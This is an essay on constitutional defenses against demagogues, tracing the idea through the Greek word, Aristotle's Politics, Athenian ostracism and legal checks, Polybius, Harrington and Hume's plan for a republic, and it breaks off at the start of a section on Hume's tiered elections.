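# Constitutional defenses against demagogues, from Aristotle to the Federalist Papers

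## What a demagogue was, and what a constitution can do about one

A demagogue, in the modern sense, is a leader who gains power by flattering the people and attacking their supposed enemies. The fear that such leaders end free government is very old. One of its best-known statements is in the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to defend the proposed U.S. Constitution. In *The Federalist 1*, Hamilton warned the people of New York that most of the men who had overturned the liberties of republics had begun by courting the people, "commencing Demagogues and ending Tyrants."

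The warning reflects a difficulty for any government that depends on popular choice. Winning support and governing well take different abilities, and voters mostly see the first. Plato gave the problem its classic form in the *Gorgias*, where the famous rhetoric teacher Gorgias boasts that if a doctor and a trained speaker competed before an assembly for the post of physician, the speaker would get it. Gorgias's defense is that the Athenians built their docks and Long Walls, on which the city's power rested, on the advice of the statesmen Themistocles and Pericles, not of the experts. Jordović (2026) discusses this defense at length in *The Golden Age of Athenian Democracy and the Origins of the Demagogue-Tyrant*. A persuasive man may therefore also be a competent one, but a listener in the crowd has little to go on in telling whether he is.

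### The Greek word

In Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BCE, adult male citizens met in an assembly, listened to speeches and voted on public business themselves. They chose most magistrates by lot and elected a few, above all the generals. But the most influential men might hold no office. Any citizen could speak, and a handful of practiced orators shaped policy from the speakers' platform. Jordović argues that because there were no parties, citizens attached themselves to individual speakers, whose popularity did not depend on any organization. Following the historian Moses Finley, Ballacci (2025) concludes in *Ancient Demagoguery and Contemporary Populism* that every Athenian politician had to be a demagogue to some extent, because his only power was what he could win by talking.

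The word *dēmagōgos* joins *dēmos*, the people, to *agein*, to lead. The earliest surviving use of this word or a related one is in the *Knights*, a comedy that Aristophanes staged in 424 BCE against Cleon, the leading popular politician of the day. The play portrays Athens as a household whose master, Demos, is elderly, greedy and easily flattered. Cleon is the slave Paphlagon, who runs the house by promising higher pay for jurors, taking credit for successes abroad, slandering the other slaves and producing oracles to suit his policy. His enemies recruit a sausage-seller to outdo him, and one of them explains that leading the people (*dēmagōgia*) is no longer a job for a man of education and good character.

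The words "no longer" suggest that it once had been. The classicist Edith Hall, in *A Short History of the Term Demagogue* (2018), finds no negative connotation in the line. Jordović agrees that the word was neutral at first but thinks its meaning was changing when Aristophanes wrote, because a few lines later the playwright associates it with a repulsive voice, low birth and marketplace morals.

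Melissa Lane, a historian of political thought, concluded in 2012 that classical Athenians had no fixed contrast between the good statesman and the bad demagogue. They openly distinguished good leaders from bad ones, but had no single word that condemned the bad ones as a type. On her account, as Ballacci summarizes it, Plato created the type by describing the true statesman and then his opposite. Aristotle supplied the name (Plato never uses *dēmagōgos*), and Plutarch, some four centuries later, combined the two and passed the contrast on to modern readers.

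The surviving speeches of the Athenian orators partly support Lane. Tuci (2021), in *Demagogues and Demagogy in the Attic Orators*, examined about thirty uses of "demagogue" and related words and found hostile, neutral and admiring ones. Isocrates calls Pericles a good demagogue and an excellent orator, while Demosthenes' rivals used the word to attack him for taking bribes and giving the city bad advice. Speakers sometimes added "good" or "wicked" to the noun, which would be odd if the noun already expressed approval or disapproval. Tuci rejects as groundless Lane's view that the orators never use the word as abuse. He also rejects the historian Saldutti's opposite view that the word is always hostile and the "good demagogue" of the speeches is a pure abstraction. Tuci argues that a speaker who appealed to something nobody believed in would have weakened his own case.

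Simonton (2026), in *The origin and meaning of 'demagogue'*, reopens the question with a passage from Xenophon's history *Hellenica* that he thinks recent scholars have overlooked. In 404 BCE, after Sparta had defeated Athens, thirty oligarchs took over the city and began killing opponents. Two of them, Critias and Theramenes, fell out, and Xenophon gives their speeches. Critias complains that nobody objects more than Theramenes "when we wish to put some demagogue out of the way." Simonton infers that even oligarchs used "demagogue" for orators whose policies hurt the elite, and not for democratic politicians the elite could live with. Using this distinction, he finds that the fifth-century sources are uniformly negative about demagogues and that later authors largely accepted this view. An earlier exchange in Xenophon's account fits this reading. Theramenes had argued that it made no sense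 to kill a man because the commons honored him if he did the aristocrats no harm.

This is good evidence for how oligarchs talked, or at least for how Xenophon, writing later, thought they had talked, but much weaker evidence for how the word sounded to Cleon's supporters. Jordović takes the word in the same line to mean simply a partisan leader of the people who opposes oligarchy. A second line probably doesn't support Simonton. In the English translation, Xenophon's Theramenes denies that he ever "joined hands with demagogues or despots," but "demagogues" is probably the translator's choice, because Tuci and Jordović each list places where Xenophon uses the Greek word and neither list includes this one. Tuci had also warned, against Saldutti, that the fifth-century examples are too few to support a conclusion about the word's original sense. On the present evidence, it seems safest to say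 that some Athenians used the word as an insult by the end of the fifth century, and that others went on using it for decades without meaning it as an insult.

Simonton and Hall differ more over the word than over whether the insult was fair. Hall points out that Aristophanes and Thucydides both had personal reasons to dislike Cleon, and that no account by his poorer supporters survives. In a lecture summarized by the research project ClassDem (2024), Simonton collected the names that Greek elites gave to popular leaders (dogs, ticks, monsters, madmen) and concluded that these leaders had in fact mobilized popular support, mediated class conflict and challenged elite dominance. *Demagogues and Demagoguery in Hellenistic Greece* (2022), his study of the period after Alexander, groups the elite's complaints under persecution of the rich, undignified pandering, and stirring up the common people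 for war. Only part of that list is misgovernment by any neutral standard, and a rich defendant might have described the same leader very differently from a poor juror.

The word's meaning kept changing. Urso (2019), in *Δημαγωγοί e δημαγωγία nella storiografia greca d'età romana*, finds that the historian Polybius knew only the hostile sense, while later Greek historians drifted back toward "leader of the people." Urso adds that Plutarch sometimes used a different verb for currying favor, to keep the old one for leading, which is slightly at odds with the role Lane gives him. Hall dates the shift in English to 1649. Ten days after the execution of Charles I, royalists published a book in the king's name that blamed "the chief Demagogues and Patrones of Tumults" for rousing the people against him. John Milton protested against "this Goblin word" and called the men in question good patriots,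 but by Hamilton's time the hostile sense was the normal one.

### From demagogue to tyrant

Hamilton's idea that the demagogue grows into a tyrant is also Greek. As Jordović describes it, a leader hungry for power exploits social hatreds, turns the poor against the rich, provokes civil strife and ends as sole ruler. Scholars usually credit the idea to Plato, who wrote in the *Republic* that the people always set up one man as their champion and that tyranny grows only from this root. Aristotle gave the most detailed version, in which demagogues flourish where the assembly's decrees override the law.

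Jordović thinks the elements are older, dating from the age of Pericles in the middle of the fifth century. Herodotus has the Persian Darius argue that under democracy corrupt men band together until a champion of the people stops them, and that the grateful people then make him king. Darius means this as praise. Herodotus also tells of Deioces, a Mede who secretly wanted absolute power. He made his name as an honest judge, waited until everyone depended on him, and then resigned. Lawlessness came back worse than before, his friends proposed a monarchy, and the Medes chose him as king. Jordović sees likenesses to Pericles in the length of the reign, the great building program and the careful distance from ordinary company, though he does not think Herodotus meant the story as an attack on Pericles. Deioces flattered nobody and judged well, so anyone screening candidates for the usual marks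 of a demagogue would have missed him.

The historical cases do not fit the theory neatly. Modern scholars have commonly taken two tyrants as its models, Pisistratus of Athens in the sixth century BCE and Dionysius I of Syracuse at the end of the fifth. Jordović doubts that either is a good model. He argues that later writers read the class conflict of their own day back into the career of Pisistratus, and that Dionysius, who certainly used a demagogue's methods, exploited his fellow citizens' fear of Carthage rather than hatred of the rich. Not every dangerous popular leader aimed at tyranny, either. The orator Lysias says that Phrynichus, Peisander and other demagogues went over to the oligarchs in 411 BCE because they feared punishment for what they had done to the people.

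### Hamilton's warning in 1787

Hamilton was defending a Constitution drafted in Philadelphia in the summer of 1787, at a convention he attended as a delegate. It would replace a loose confederation of thirteen states with a stronger national government, and it needed approval from state conventions. The *Federalist* essays, which ran in New York newspapers under the shared name "Publius," were part of the campaign to win that approval. Ballotpedia's *Federalist No. 1 by Alexander Hamilton (1787)* credits Hamilton with 51 of the 85 essays.

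The Federalist Papers are advocacy, and Hamilton tells his readers that he has made up his mind and will not pretend to deliberate. He is fairer to his opponents than his famous remark about demagogues suggests. He grants that wise and good men often take the wrong side of great questions, and that ambition and greed influence those who are right as well as those who are wrong. But he still uses the remark to answer critics who said that the Constitution endangered the people's rights. He replies that dangerous ambition hides more often behind zeal for those rights than behind zeal for strong government.

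He offers this as a lesson of history but names no cases. He claims that most tyrants had once been demagogues, but if popular leaders are common and tyrants rare, most demagogues could still be harmless. Cleon, whom later critics treated as the model demagogue, never became a tyrant and died commanding troops in the field. A rule strict enough to keep the few future tyrants out of office may therefore also exclude many leaders who are merely popular with the poor.

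### Three kinds of defense

The makers of a constitution can try to get better people into office, they can limit what officeholders can do, or they can remove the causes that give demagogues a following. Most writers in this tradition combine these approaches, but each approach rests on different assumptions and fails in a different way.

Choosing better people usually means adding a filter between the voters and an office, where a smaller body chooses or excludes candidates. The famous example is the American plan for electors to choose the president. A filter helps only if the smaller body can tell competence from persuasiveness better than the voters can, and the ancient disagreement over Pericles suggests how hard that is. Thucydides admired Pericles as an incorruptible leader who would anger the crowd when it needed correcting, and blamed his successors for indulging it. Plato counted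 Pericles among the flatterers, saying he gave the Athenians ships, walls and public pay and left them worse. Both writers were highly intelligent and knew how events had turned out, yet they disagreed about which kind of leader he was. A filter on offices would also have left much of the Athenian problem unsolved, because an orator could lead the assembly without holding office.

The great advantage of limits on power is that nobody has to identify the demagogue in advance. Herodotus has a defender of democracy praise choosing magistrates by lot, making them account for their conduct, and deliberating openly. All of these make it harder for one man to gather power, whatever his character. So does placing standing law above the assembly's decrees. But limits bind able leaders as tightly as bad ones, which is why Hamilton insisted in the same essay that "the vigour of government is essential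 to the security of liberty." A persuasive enough leader may also talk the people into lifting the limits.

The remaining approach is to address the causes of demagoguery, above all the conflict between rich and poor. Ballacci notes that Aristotle valued a large middle class, whose members are less inclined to split the city into warring camps. Fear of a foreign enemy can serve a demagogue just as well as poverty can, as the case of Dionysius shows. Relief for the poor is also an awkward remedy, because critics tended to call it demagoguery. Plato held that Pericles had made the Athenians idle and greedy by introducing public pay. Isocrates, in a speech that Tuci discusses, made the opposite charge against the bad demagogues of his own day, that they kept the people in need so that the people would stay dependent on them.

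## Aristotle: how demagogues arise and what stops them

In the *Politics*, Aristotle treats the demagogue as a cause of political breakdown. He could draw on his own experience of Athens, where he lived for most of his adult life as a resident foreigner with no vote, and on the histories of 158 constitutions that his school compiled. Lockwood, in *In Praise of Solon*, stresses that Aristotle had a practical aim. He wanted to know what destroys each form of government and how a statesman can make it last. Like Plato, Aristotle judged demagogues very harshly, but Giorgini (2024), in *The Emergence of Populism in Classical Athens*, points out that Aristotle based his judgment on actual events and not on a theory. His criticism was also narrower than Plato's. As Ballacci notes, he did not equate democracy with demagoguery, and he tied demagogues above all to the worst of several kinds of democracy.

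### How decrees come to override laws

Aristotle classifies democracies by who may take part and whether the law binds them. Lockwood counts four kinds (some scholars count five because of a variant in the manuscripts), and the assembly stands above the law only in the last. A law (*nomos*) here means a standing general rule, and a decree (*psēphisma*) is the assembly's decision on a particular matter. Aristotle thinks that in a proper constitution the law is supreme and magistrates judge particular cases.

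In Aristotle's account, demagogues become powerful by referring every question to the assembly, whose decrees then override the laws. The people now control everything, and the demagogues control the people's votes. Magistrates lose their authority at the same time, because anyone with a complaint against an official says that the people should judge it, and the people gladly accept. Once neither laws nor officials restrain the people, they rule as a single monarch made up of many men, and a monarch under no law is a tyrant. Aristotle compares the people's decrees to a tyrant's edicts and the demagogue to the flatterer at a tyrant's court, and he says that the "better citizens" suffer under both kinds of rule. Aristotle is willing to say that such a city has no constitution at all, because decrees deal only with particular cases.

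Franco San Román (2021), in *El nómos, el demagogós y el pséphisma*, points out that the people in Aristotle's account are sovereign mainly in name, since they obey the men who shape their opinions. She also notes that Aristotle blames demagogues for putting decrees above the laws, yet says that demagogues appear where the laws are already not supreme. She takes this to mean that weak laws allow demagogues to arise, and demagogues then weaken the laws further. That is probably the best reading, but it doesn't explain how the process starts.

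The rise of demagogues may start with public pay. Lockwood regards pay for attending the assembly and the courts as the crucial difference between the last kind of democracy and the others, because it lets the poor afford to spend their days on public business. Competition for office may also start it. Aristotle says that where the whole people elects the magistrates and there is no property qualification for office, men who want office court the people until they have set the people above the laws. This could happen without any of these men intending it, if each candidate promised the voters slightly more power than his rival did.

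### Oligarchs and tyrants

Aristotle thought a democracy in the hands of demagogues could fall to the rich or to a tyrant. In his own day the rich were the more likely danger. He writes in Book V of the *Politics* that demagogues prosecute rich men individually or stir up the crowd against all of them, and break up their estates or use up their incomes on public services. Rich men who had been enemies then join forces, since "a common danger unites even the bitterest enemies."

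Aristotle gives several examples. At Cos, wicked demagogues arose, and the notables, his term for the rich and well-born, united and overthrew the democracy. At Rhodes, the demagogues provided pay for the people and withheld the money the city owed its trierarchs, the rich citizens who fitted out warships. The trierarchs, who also faced lawsuits, united and overthrew the democracy. At Heraclea, soon after the colony was founded, the demagogues drove out the notables, who returned together and ended the democracy. At Megara, the demagogues expelled so many notables to confiscate their property that the exiles were eventually able to return, defeat the people in battle and set up an oligarchy.

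Aristotle claims that most revolutions against democracies followed this pattern, but he spends only a sentence or two on each case and does not count the democracies in which demagogues attacked the rich and no revolution followed. He also does not always give the same cause. Earlier in Book V he attributes the fall of democracy at Megara to a defeat that resulted from disorder and anarchy, and for Rhodes he mentions contempt for the democracy as well as fear of lawsuits. The accounts are compatible, but they make it hard to say how much of the damage the demagogues did.

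Aristotle says that in earlier times the demagogue often took power himself. Peisistratus led a faction at Athens against the men of the plain. Theagenes of Megara won the people's trust by slaughtering the cattle of the wealthy, which he found grazing by the river on others' land. Dionysius of Syracuse denounced the rich and a man named Daphnaeus. Aristotle later adds Cypselus of Corinth and Panaetius of Leontini, and remarks that almost all tyrants had once been demagogues. Hamilton's warning in 1787 closely resembles this remark but omits its qualifications. Aristotle limits the claim to the period when cities had grown powerful, and he lists other tyrants who began as kings, like Pheidon of Argos, or as holders of great offices, like Phalaris.

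Aristotle's more important qualification is that the old demagogues could become tyrants because they were also generals. By his own day, he says, rhetoric had developed so far that orators led the people, but they knew too little about war to seize power, with only a few minor exceptions. He adds that cities used to give individual magistrates enormous powers, and that a tyranny at Miletus grew out of one such office. On this account, persuasion was not enough to make a tyrant. Dionysius came to power in 405 BCE, well into the age of the orators, but he fits the rule because he first got himself elected general. Daphnaeus, also a general, had failed to save the city of Acragas from Carthage, which supports Jordović's view that Dionysius exploited fear of a foreign enemy at least as much as hatred of the rich.

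Aristotle's last reason for the old tyrannies is in tension with his advice elsewhere. He says the people used to live in the country, busy with their farms, and ambitious commanders took advantage of this. Yet Book VI of the *Politics* describes farmers as the best population for a democracy, because they have little time for the assembly and do not covet other people's property. A city of farmers was therefore well protected against orators but rather poorly against generals, since Aristotle admits in the same book that farmers put up with tyrants as long as they could go on working.

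### Keeping dangerous men out of powerful offices

Several of Aristotle's remedies limit what a man can do with an office. He recommends short terms, as brief as six months where many citizens are of equal rank, because it is hard to do great harm in a short time and holding office for long leads to tyranny. He also advises cities to give moderate honors over a long period rather than great honors all at once, since sudden success spoils people. A city that has already given great honors all at once should take them back gradually. Aristotle would exile a man whose friends or money give him too much power.

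Such rules last only as long as people are willing to keep them. Thurii, a Greek city in southern Italy, barred generals from serving again for five years. Some young men who were popular with the soldiers set out to abolish this law, knowing that the people would gladly keep electing them. The councillors resisted at first, then gave way because they believed this would be the only change. More changes followed, and the young men's party came to rule the city as a closed oligarchy.

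Other remedies concern how men win office. To stop candidates from courting the people, Aristotle would have magistrates elected by the separate tribes, the groups into which a city divided its citizens, rather than by the whole people. He calls this a more or less complete cure but does not explain why it works. Presumably a speaker who can sway one large meeting has more trouble with several smaller ones, and a man elected by one tribe cannot claim to speak for everybody. At Heraea, in the Peloponnese, the citizens replaced elections with selection by lot because voters kept choosing their own partisans. Aristotle cites this as a constitutional change made without a revolution, but he does not recommend it. Selection by lot makes canvassing useless but ignores ability. He has more praise for Tarentum, which filled some offices by lot to give the people a share in them and others by vote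 to improve the city's government.

The closest thing in the *Politics* to a modern filter was at Mantinea, also in the Peloponnese. Representatives drawn in turn from the whole people chose the magistrates, while the citizens as a body kept the power to deliberate on public business. Aristotle counts this indirect election as democratic, but he cites it to show that farmers, who would rather work than govern, are content with a small share in appointments. He never claims that the representatives chose better men than the people would have chosen, or that they kept demagogues out. If the citizens took turns as representatives, the city probably did not select them for their judgment.

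To get good men into office, Aristotle wanted all the citizens to elect the magistrates and examine their conduct afterwards, but only men with enough property or special ability to hold the great offices. He expects the people to choose good men willingly, and the good men to rule justly because they have to answer to others. Lockwood traces the idea to Aristotle's admiration for Solon, the Athenian lawgiver of the early sixth century BCE. In Aristotle's view, Solon gave the people the minimum power they needed, which was to elect and audit officials. Without it, they would have been slaves and enemies of the state. In the developed Athenian system, courts reviewed officials' acts and accounts every year. Aristotle also argued that many people judging together can judge better than one, and Lockwood links his trust in audits to that argument.

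Aristotle names three qualifications for the highest offices: loyalty to the established constitution, ability to do the work, and virtue and justice of the kind that suits the constitution. If no candidate has all three, he says, the city should consider which quality is rare. Few men have military skill and many are decent, so it should choose a general for his skill. For a steward or treasurer, it should look for more than ordinary virtue, because the knowledge these jobs require is common. Aristotle thinks even an able and loyal man needs virtue, because he may lack self-control. People often neglect their own interests despite knowing and caring about them, and they may neglect the public's interests in the same way.

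This is sensible advice for most appointments but risky for generals. Aristotle's example of a hard choice is between a good general who is a bad man and no friend to the constitution, and another man who is loyal and just. He favors the general, although his history of tyranny is largely about popular generals. Perhaps he expected short terms and audits to contain such a man. He also assumes that whoever makes the choice can see which candidate has the skill, but he offers no test for telling an able man from a merely persuasive one.

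### Reducing the rewards of demagoguery

Most demagogues of Aristotle's time were orators, and rules about offices did not restrain an orator who held none. Aristotle therefore proposed to take away what they could offer their followers. Demagogues pleased the people by having the courts confiscate property for the public treasury. He proposed a law that would make the property of the condemned sacred instead. Offenders would have as much to fear as before, but the people would be less eager to convict because they would gain nothing from it. He also wanted few public trials and heavy penalties for groundless accusations, because accusers targeted the notables, not members of the popular party.

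Athens already had some deterrents of this kind. According to *The Penalty for Frivolous Prosecutions in Athenian Law*, both parties to a private suit over more than 1,000 drachmas paid a court fee of thirty drachmas, and a man who unsuccessfully appealed the loss of his citizenship became a slave. In many public prosecutions, the kind that worried Aristotle, an accuser who won less than a fifth of the votes owed 1,000 drachmas. These measures made hopeless accusations expensive but did little about false accusations that were popular, which Aristotle's rule about sacred property was meant to address.

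Pay for public service raised a similar problem. A city without revenues could pay citizens to attend assemblies and serve on juries only by taxing or robbing the rich, which had already overthrown many democracies. Aristotle advised such a city to hold few assemblies and to use large juries that sat for only a few days. Where there was a surplus, he wanted to stop demagogues from handing it out, because the poor would soon need more. He compared such help to pouring water into a leaky cask. He still supported relief, because "extreme poverty lowers the character of the democracy," but he wanted the city to save its surplus and distribute it in sums large enough to buy a small farm or start a trade. He could therefore distinguish relief from demagoguery by whether it left people less in need of the next payment, without having to judge anyone's motives.

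Aristotle wants a large middle class for the same reason. He says open conflict breaks out when rich and poor are evenly matched and there is little or no middle class between them, since neither side would attack a plainly stronger opponent. A large middle class makes such an even match less likely and leaves a demagogue with a smaller faction to lead.

Aristotle says that education contributes most to the survival of a constitution, and that everyone neglects it. By education he means training the young in the habits that keep their constitution going, which may not be the habits its supporters enjoy most. Extreme democrats think that freedom means doing as one likes, but Aristotle wanted citizens to understand that living by the rules of the constitution is not slavery. Citizens who believed this would presumably be slower to applaud a speaker who said no law should stand in their way.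 But such training takes a generation, and he does not explain here how a city that already has demagogues would begin it.

### Ostracism and the courts at Athens

The supremacy of law most directly counters the mechanism in Book IV. If the assembly cannot override standing rules, a demagogue gains much less by referring everything to it. Aristotle adds that people should obey the law especially in small matters, because small breaches go unnoticed and add up, as small expenses eat up a fortune. He does not say in these passages who should hold the assembly to the law, a problem for which the Athenians tried several arrangements.

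The Athenians' oldest defense was ostracism, a vote to banish a citizen for ten years. It is traditionally credited to Cleisthenes, who reformed the constitution at the end of the sixth century. Each voter scratched a name on a potsherd, and the man with the most votes had to leave, though he kept his citizenship and property. Nobody had to prove that he had done anything wrong. As Lockwood shows, Aristotle was divided about the practice. He accepted that a city may have to remove someone whose power is out of all proportion, but he thought that ostracism usually served private ends, and that citizens should gladly obey a man of outstanding virtue. He thought it far better to prevent anyone from becoming so powerful than to find a remedy afterward.

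The physical evidence supports his suspicion about private ends. Excavators at Athens have found more than 11,000 of these sherds, including a batch of 190 that bear the name of Themistocles in a few people's handwriting. Someone had evidently prepared them to hand out to voters. Plutarch says that the last person ostracized, around 416 BCE, was the demagogue Hyperbolus, and that he lost the vote because two stronger politicians, Nicias and Alcibiades, united their followers against him. The vote removed a demagogue but left in the city Alcibiades, whom many Athenians suspected of aiming at tyranny.

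According to *Making direct democracy work* (Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren, 2018), the *graphē paranomōn*, a prosecution for making an unlawful proposal, replaced ostracism as the main way to control politicians around 415 BCE. Anyone who had made a proposal in the assembly could be charged, and a conviction could bring a severe penalty. This was important because the usual audits covered only officials. Giorgini notes that Athenian magistrates had to answer for their conduct under a complex system, while the citizens who voted in the assembly and sat as judges answered to nobody. The new prosecution made a speaker answerable for his proposals even if he held no office.

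An opponent could bring the charge before a decree had finally passed. *The Arginousai Trial and «Judicial Review»* uses as its key example a measure that a citizen named Euktemon introduced in the council. Androtion challenged it when the assembly had clearly favored it in a preliminary vote but had not yet debated it. *The time limit (prothesmia) in the graphe paranomon* cites an ancient statement that whoever proposed a law or decree could not be prosecuted after one year. Other sources confirm the limit for laws, but the scholar Carawan suspects that the statement is mistaken about decrees.

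Xenophon describes how this safeguard failed in 406 BCE. After a sea battle at the Arginusae islands, a politician named Callixenus proposed that the assembly judge the Athenian generals together, by a single vote, for failing to rescue shipwrecked crews. His opponents announced that they would prosecute him for making an unlawful proposal. The crowd shouted that it was monstrous to prevent the people from doing what they wished, and another speaker moved that the objectors face the same vote as the generals. The objectors withdrew their challenge, and the assembly condemned the generals. This meeting shows most of Aristotle's mechanism, including how the law collapses when enough people want to override it.

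The procedure had a longer and calmer history in the fourth century. Lyttkens and colleagues count 35 known cases between 403 and 322 BCE. Many of these prosecutions attacked decrees honoring individuals, so they were at least related to Aristotle's worry about excessive honors. During the same period the Athenians broadened the idea of illegality to include proposals that were merely undesirable. Such a trial let the city reconsider a policy, which was a useful check on a hasty vote, but it no longer tested whether a decree agreed with the law.

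Ordinary citizens judged these cases. Cammack (2013), in *Rethinking Athenian Democracy*, argues that ancient sources point to the courts, rather than the assembly, as the most significant and distinctively democratic institution in Athens. The Athenians were thus checking one popular body with another. But Lockwood recounts that some of Solon's critics blamed him for giving the courts authority over every case, because politicians then flattered the people as they would a tyrant. Aristotle defended Solon on this point and blamed an accident of history. The common people, who rowed the fleet, had won Athens its naval power and grown more confident as a result.

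After 403 BCE the Athenians also separated lawmaking from the assembly's ordinary business. The orators cite a rule that no decree could override a law, and changes to the laws went to special lawmakers, the *nomothetai*. Hansen (1985), in *Athenian "Nomothesia"*, concludes that the *nomothetai* always came from the panel of 6,000 citizens who served as jurors, and that they voted by show of hands. They could pass a law about a particular individual only if the assembly first gave permission in a ballot with a quorum of 6,000. Opponents could still challenge a new law in court. Hansen finds that the lawmakers had already passed Leptines' law on exemptions from public duties when an opponent blocked it with a prosecution for proposing an unsuitable law.

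The annual review of the laws is harder to reconstruct because scholars disagree about whether an important piece of evidence for it, a document inserted in a speech by Demosthenes, is genuine. Mirko Canevaro has argued that the document is a forgery. Hansen (2016) defends its authenticity in *The Authenticity of the Law about Nomothesia inserted in Demosthenes Against Timokrates*.

A city with these rules does not look much like Aristotle's lawless democracy. Lockwood reports that scholars disagree about whether Aristotle had Athens in mind, and adds that demagogic manipulation seems more prominent earlier, in the Athens of Pericles, although Aristotle also complains of demagogues in his own time. The restored democracy lasted from 403 until Macedon suppressed it in 322. The legal controls may have helped it last, but so may the memory of the Thirty, whose killings had discredited oligarchy.

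### How far to trust the account

Aristotle's sympathies were with the notables. He says that in a democracy under law the "best citizens" hold the first place and there are no demagogues, which suggests that he saw upper-class leaders as the only alternative to demagogues. Franco San Román argues that when Aristotle calls demagogues *ponēroi* or *phauloi*, "bad" or "base," he may mean low birth as much as bad character, since the Greek words could mean both. She makes this point against Lane and others, who think that the phrase "wicked demagogues" in the story of Cos implies that there were good ones too. Either way, Aristotle's use of "demagogue" comes close to that of the oligarchs, who, according to Simonton, reserved the word for orators whose policies hurt the elite.

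The bias affects how Aristotle assigns blame. In all four of his main examples the notables overthrew the democracy, yet he presents the demagogues as the cause. Some demagogues probably did drive rich men out to take their property. But an oligarch who had planned a coup for other reasons would have told the same story afterwards, and Aristotle does not give the popular leaders' side. Ballacci warns that an account of demagoguery taken from Plato and Aristotle can turn into a criticism of democracy as a whole.

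Aristotle criticized oligarchs as well as demagogues. He thought democracy safer than oligarchy, because oligarchs quarrel among themselves as well as with the people. He condemned cities where oligarchs swore to be enemies of the people, and wanted them to swear the opposite. He also recognized that oligarchs could act as demagogues toward each other. At Athens, the party of Charicles gained power by courting the Thirty, and that of Phrynichus by courting the Four Hundred, the oligarchs of 411 BCE. Franco San Román adds Aristotle's example of Sparta, where even the kings had to court the ephors, a small board of magistrates whose power Aristotle compared to a tyrant's. If Aristotle was right, moving a decision from a crowd to a small committee does not end flattery. Some of his own advice also comes close to demagoguery. He tells rulers who care about the constitution to "invent terrors"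 so that the citizens stay on their guard.

Finley's essay "Athenian Demagogues" (1962) challenged this approach. Finley thought every Athenian politician had to be something of a demagogue. As Franco San Román summarizes his reasoning, a small city whose assembly decided everything needed speakers to recommend one course or another, so demagogues, good or bad, were a structural part of the system. Finley accepted that a leader could mislead the people but, according to Giorgini, argued that this happened very rarely in Athenian history.

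Finley and Aristotle partly mean different things by "demagogue", since Finley applies the word to every popular leader. But they would still disagree about what happens when the law is supreme. Aristotle expected demagogues to disappear and the best citizens to lead, while on Finley's view those citizens would be demagogues too, because they would have to win over the assembly by speaking. Finley's view fits Athens better. From the time of Pericles to the Macedonian conquest, oligarchs overthrew the democracy only twice, in 411 and 404 BCE, both times during a disastrous war, and it soon returned. *Demagogues and Demagoguery in Hellenistic Greece* finds leaders of the same kind still active in democracies after Aristotle's time, which suggests that democratic cities could survive with them.

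But Athens may have been a special case. It had silver mines, a busy port and, for much of the fifth century, an empire, so its leaders could often pay the people without ruining the rich. Aristotle thought the danger was greatest in cities that lacked such revenues and had to raise the money through property taxes and confiscations. His account may therefore be a better guide to a small city like Megara than to Athens, where he lived.

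## Hume and Madison: refining the popular choice in stages

Two centuries after Aristotle, the Greek historian Polybius argued in Book 6 of his *Histories* that every simple constitution has its own form of decay, as iron has rust. Kingship turns into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy and democracy into mob rule. Democracy starts to decay when the founders' grandchildren take equality for granted, and wealthy men who cannot win office on their merits ruin their estates by bribing the people. The people get used to gifts, then follow a bold leader, too poor for office himself, into massacre and plunder until they find a master again. Polybius's remedy was a mixed constitution like Rome's, which combined consuls, a senate and popular assemblies. Lane (2026), in *Plato to Polybius on Constitutional Change*, describes this as active counterbalancing, because each part can check the others when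 they overreach. She also reports objections from Thomas Hobbes, who thought such a state was really three factions, and John Adams, who thought the parts could not balance unless each had a veto. Polybius himself expected Rome's balance to fail one day, partly because men seeking office would flatter the populace.

A mixed constitution limits what a bad leader can do, but it does little to help the people choose a good one. James Harrington's *Oceana* (1656), a plan for an English republic, added elections in several tiers. In *Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume called *Oceana* the only valuable model of a republic yet published. *Reconstructing Oceana* (2025), a chapter in a volume on Hume's essays, traces Hume's uniform districts and tiers of representation to Harrington. But Hume objected that Harrington's rotation of offices would force able men out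 at intervals, and that landowners would evade his limit on estates by putting property in other people's names. His more serious objection was that only the senate could propose laws, which the people could then accept or refuse, so the senate could block any reform before the people voted. Hume also borrowed from Venice, whose nobles chose their chief magistrate through alternating rounds of lot and election. In his republic, the new senators shut themselves in a conclave, like cardinals, and choose the chief officers by a similarly intricate ballot. Hume doesn't explain the advantage, but such a procedure presumably makes it hard to arrange the result beforehand.

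### Hume's commonwealth

Hume published his plan in 1752 and did not expect anyone to adopt it soon. He thought a wise magistrate would never experiment on an established government, since most people obey authority because it is old. He offered it as a guide for gentle reforms, or for people who might someday found a new state "in some distant part of the world."

Hume divides Great Britain and Ireland into 100 counties of 100 parishes each. Once a year the voters of each parish meet in the church and elect one county representative by ballot, for a total of 10,000. In the final version of the essay, the voters are freeholders with land worth twenty pounds a year and, in the towns, householders worth 500 pounds. Two days later the hundred representatives of each county meet and choose ten magistrates and one senator from among themselves. The country therefore has 1,100 magistrates, including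 the 100 senators.

The senate holds the executive power, including war and peace. The representatives make the laws, each county meeting separately and casting one vote. To avoid the fault he saw in *Oceana*, Hume has the senate debate every bill first but does not make its rejection final. Ten senators can insist on sending a rejected bill to the counties, and any five counties can force a vote on a bill of their own.

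Hume built the government in tiers partly because he thought ordinary people were "good judges enough of one not very distant from them in rank or habitation," so in a parish meeting they would choose the best representative, or nearly the best. He also thought them wholly unfit to choose people for the higher offices, because their ignorance would let the "grandees" deceive them. Hume was thus at least as worried about great men misleading their inferiors as about a popular orator attacking the rich.

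His other reason was that errors spread easily in a large assembly. He quotes Cardinal de Retz, a French politician of the previous century, for the view that every large assembly is a mob, whoever its members are. When an absurd idea strikes one member, Hume says, he passes it to his neighbor, and so on through the whole assembly. If the members met in many separate bodies, each could debate safely, and a foolish idea in one would not spread to the others. Hume applied this strictly, giving London 400 representatives but never letting them meet together.

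Hume concluded that without "influence and example," good sense will always prevail among a number of people, even people of middling ability. "Always" is too strong, because separating the members helps when most of them would judge rightly on their own and do not copy one another, but it does nothing against a prejudice that every county already shares. The hundred men in each county town still meet in one room, so Hume must have believed that a hundred was few enough for calm debate.

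Hume also provided for mistakes in elections. If the runner-up for a senate seat wins more than a third of the votes, he may hold no other public office for a year, but he joins a "court of competitors" that inspects the public accounts and can accuse anyone before the senate. The senators' defeated rivals therefore watch over them and have a strong motive to find misconduct. Any twenty counties can bar a man from all public offices for a year, and any thirty can bar him for three. This resembles Athenian ostracism, except that the man stays in the country and at least twenty counties have to agree.

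### What the tiers let through

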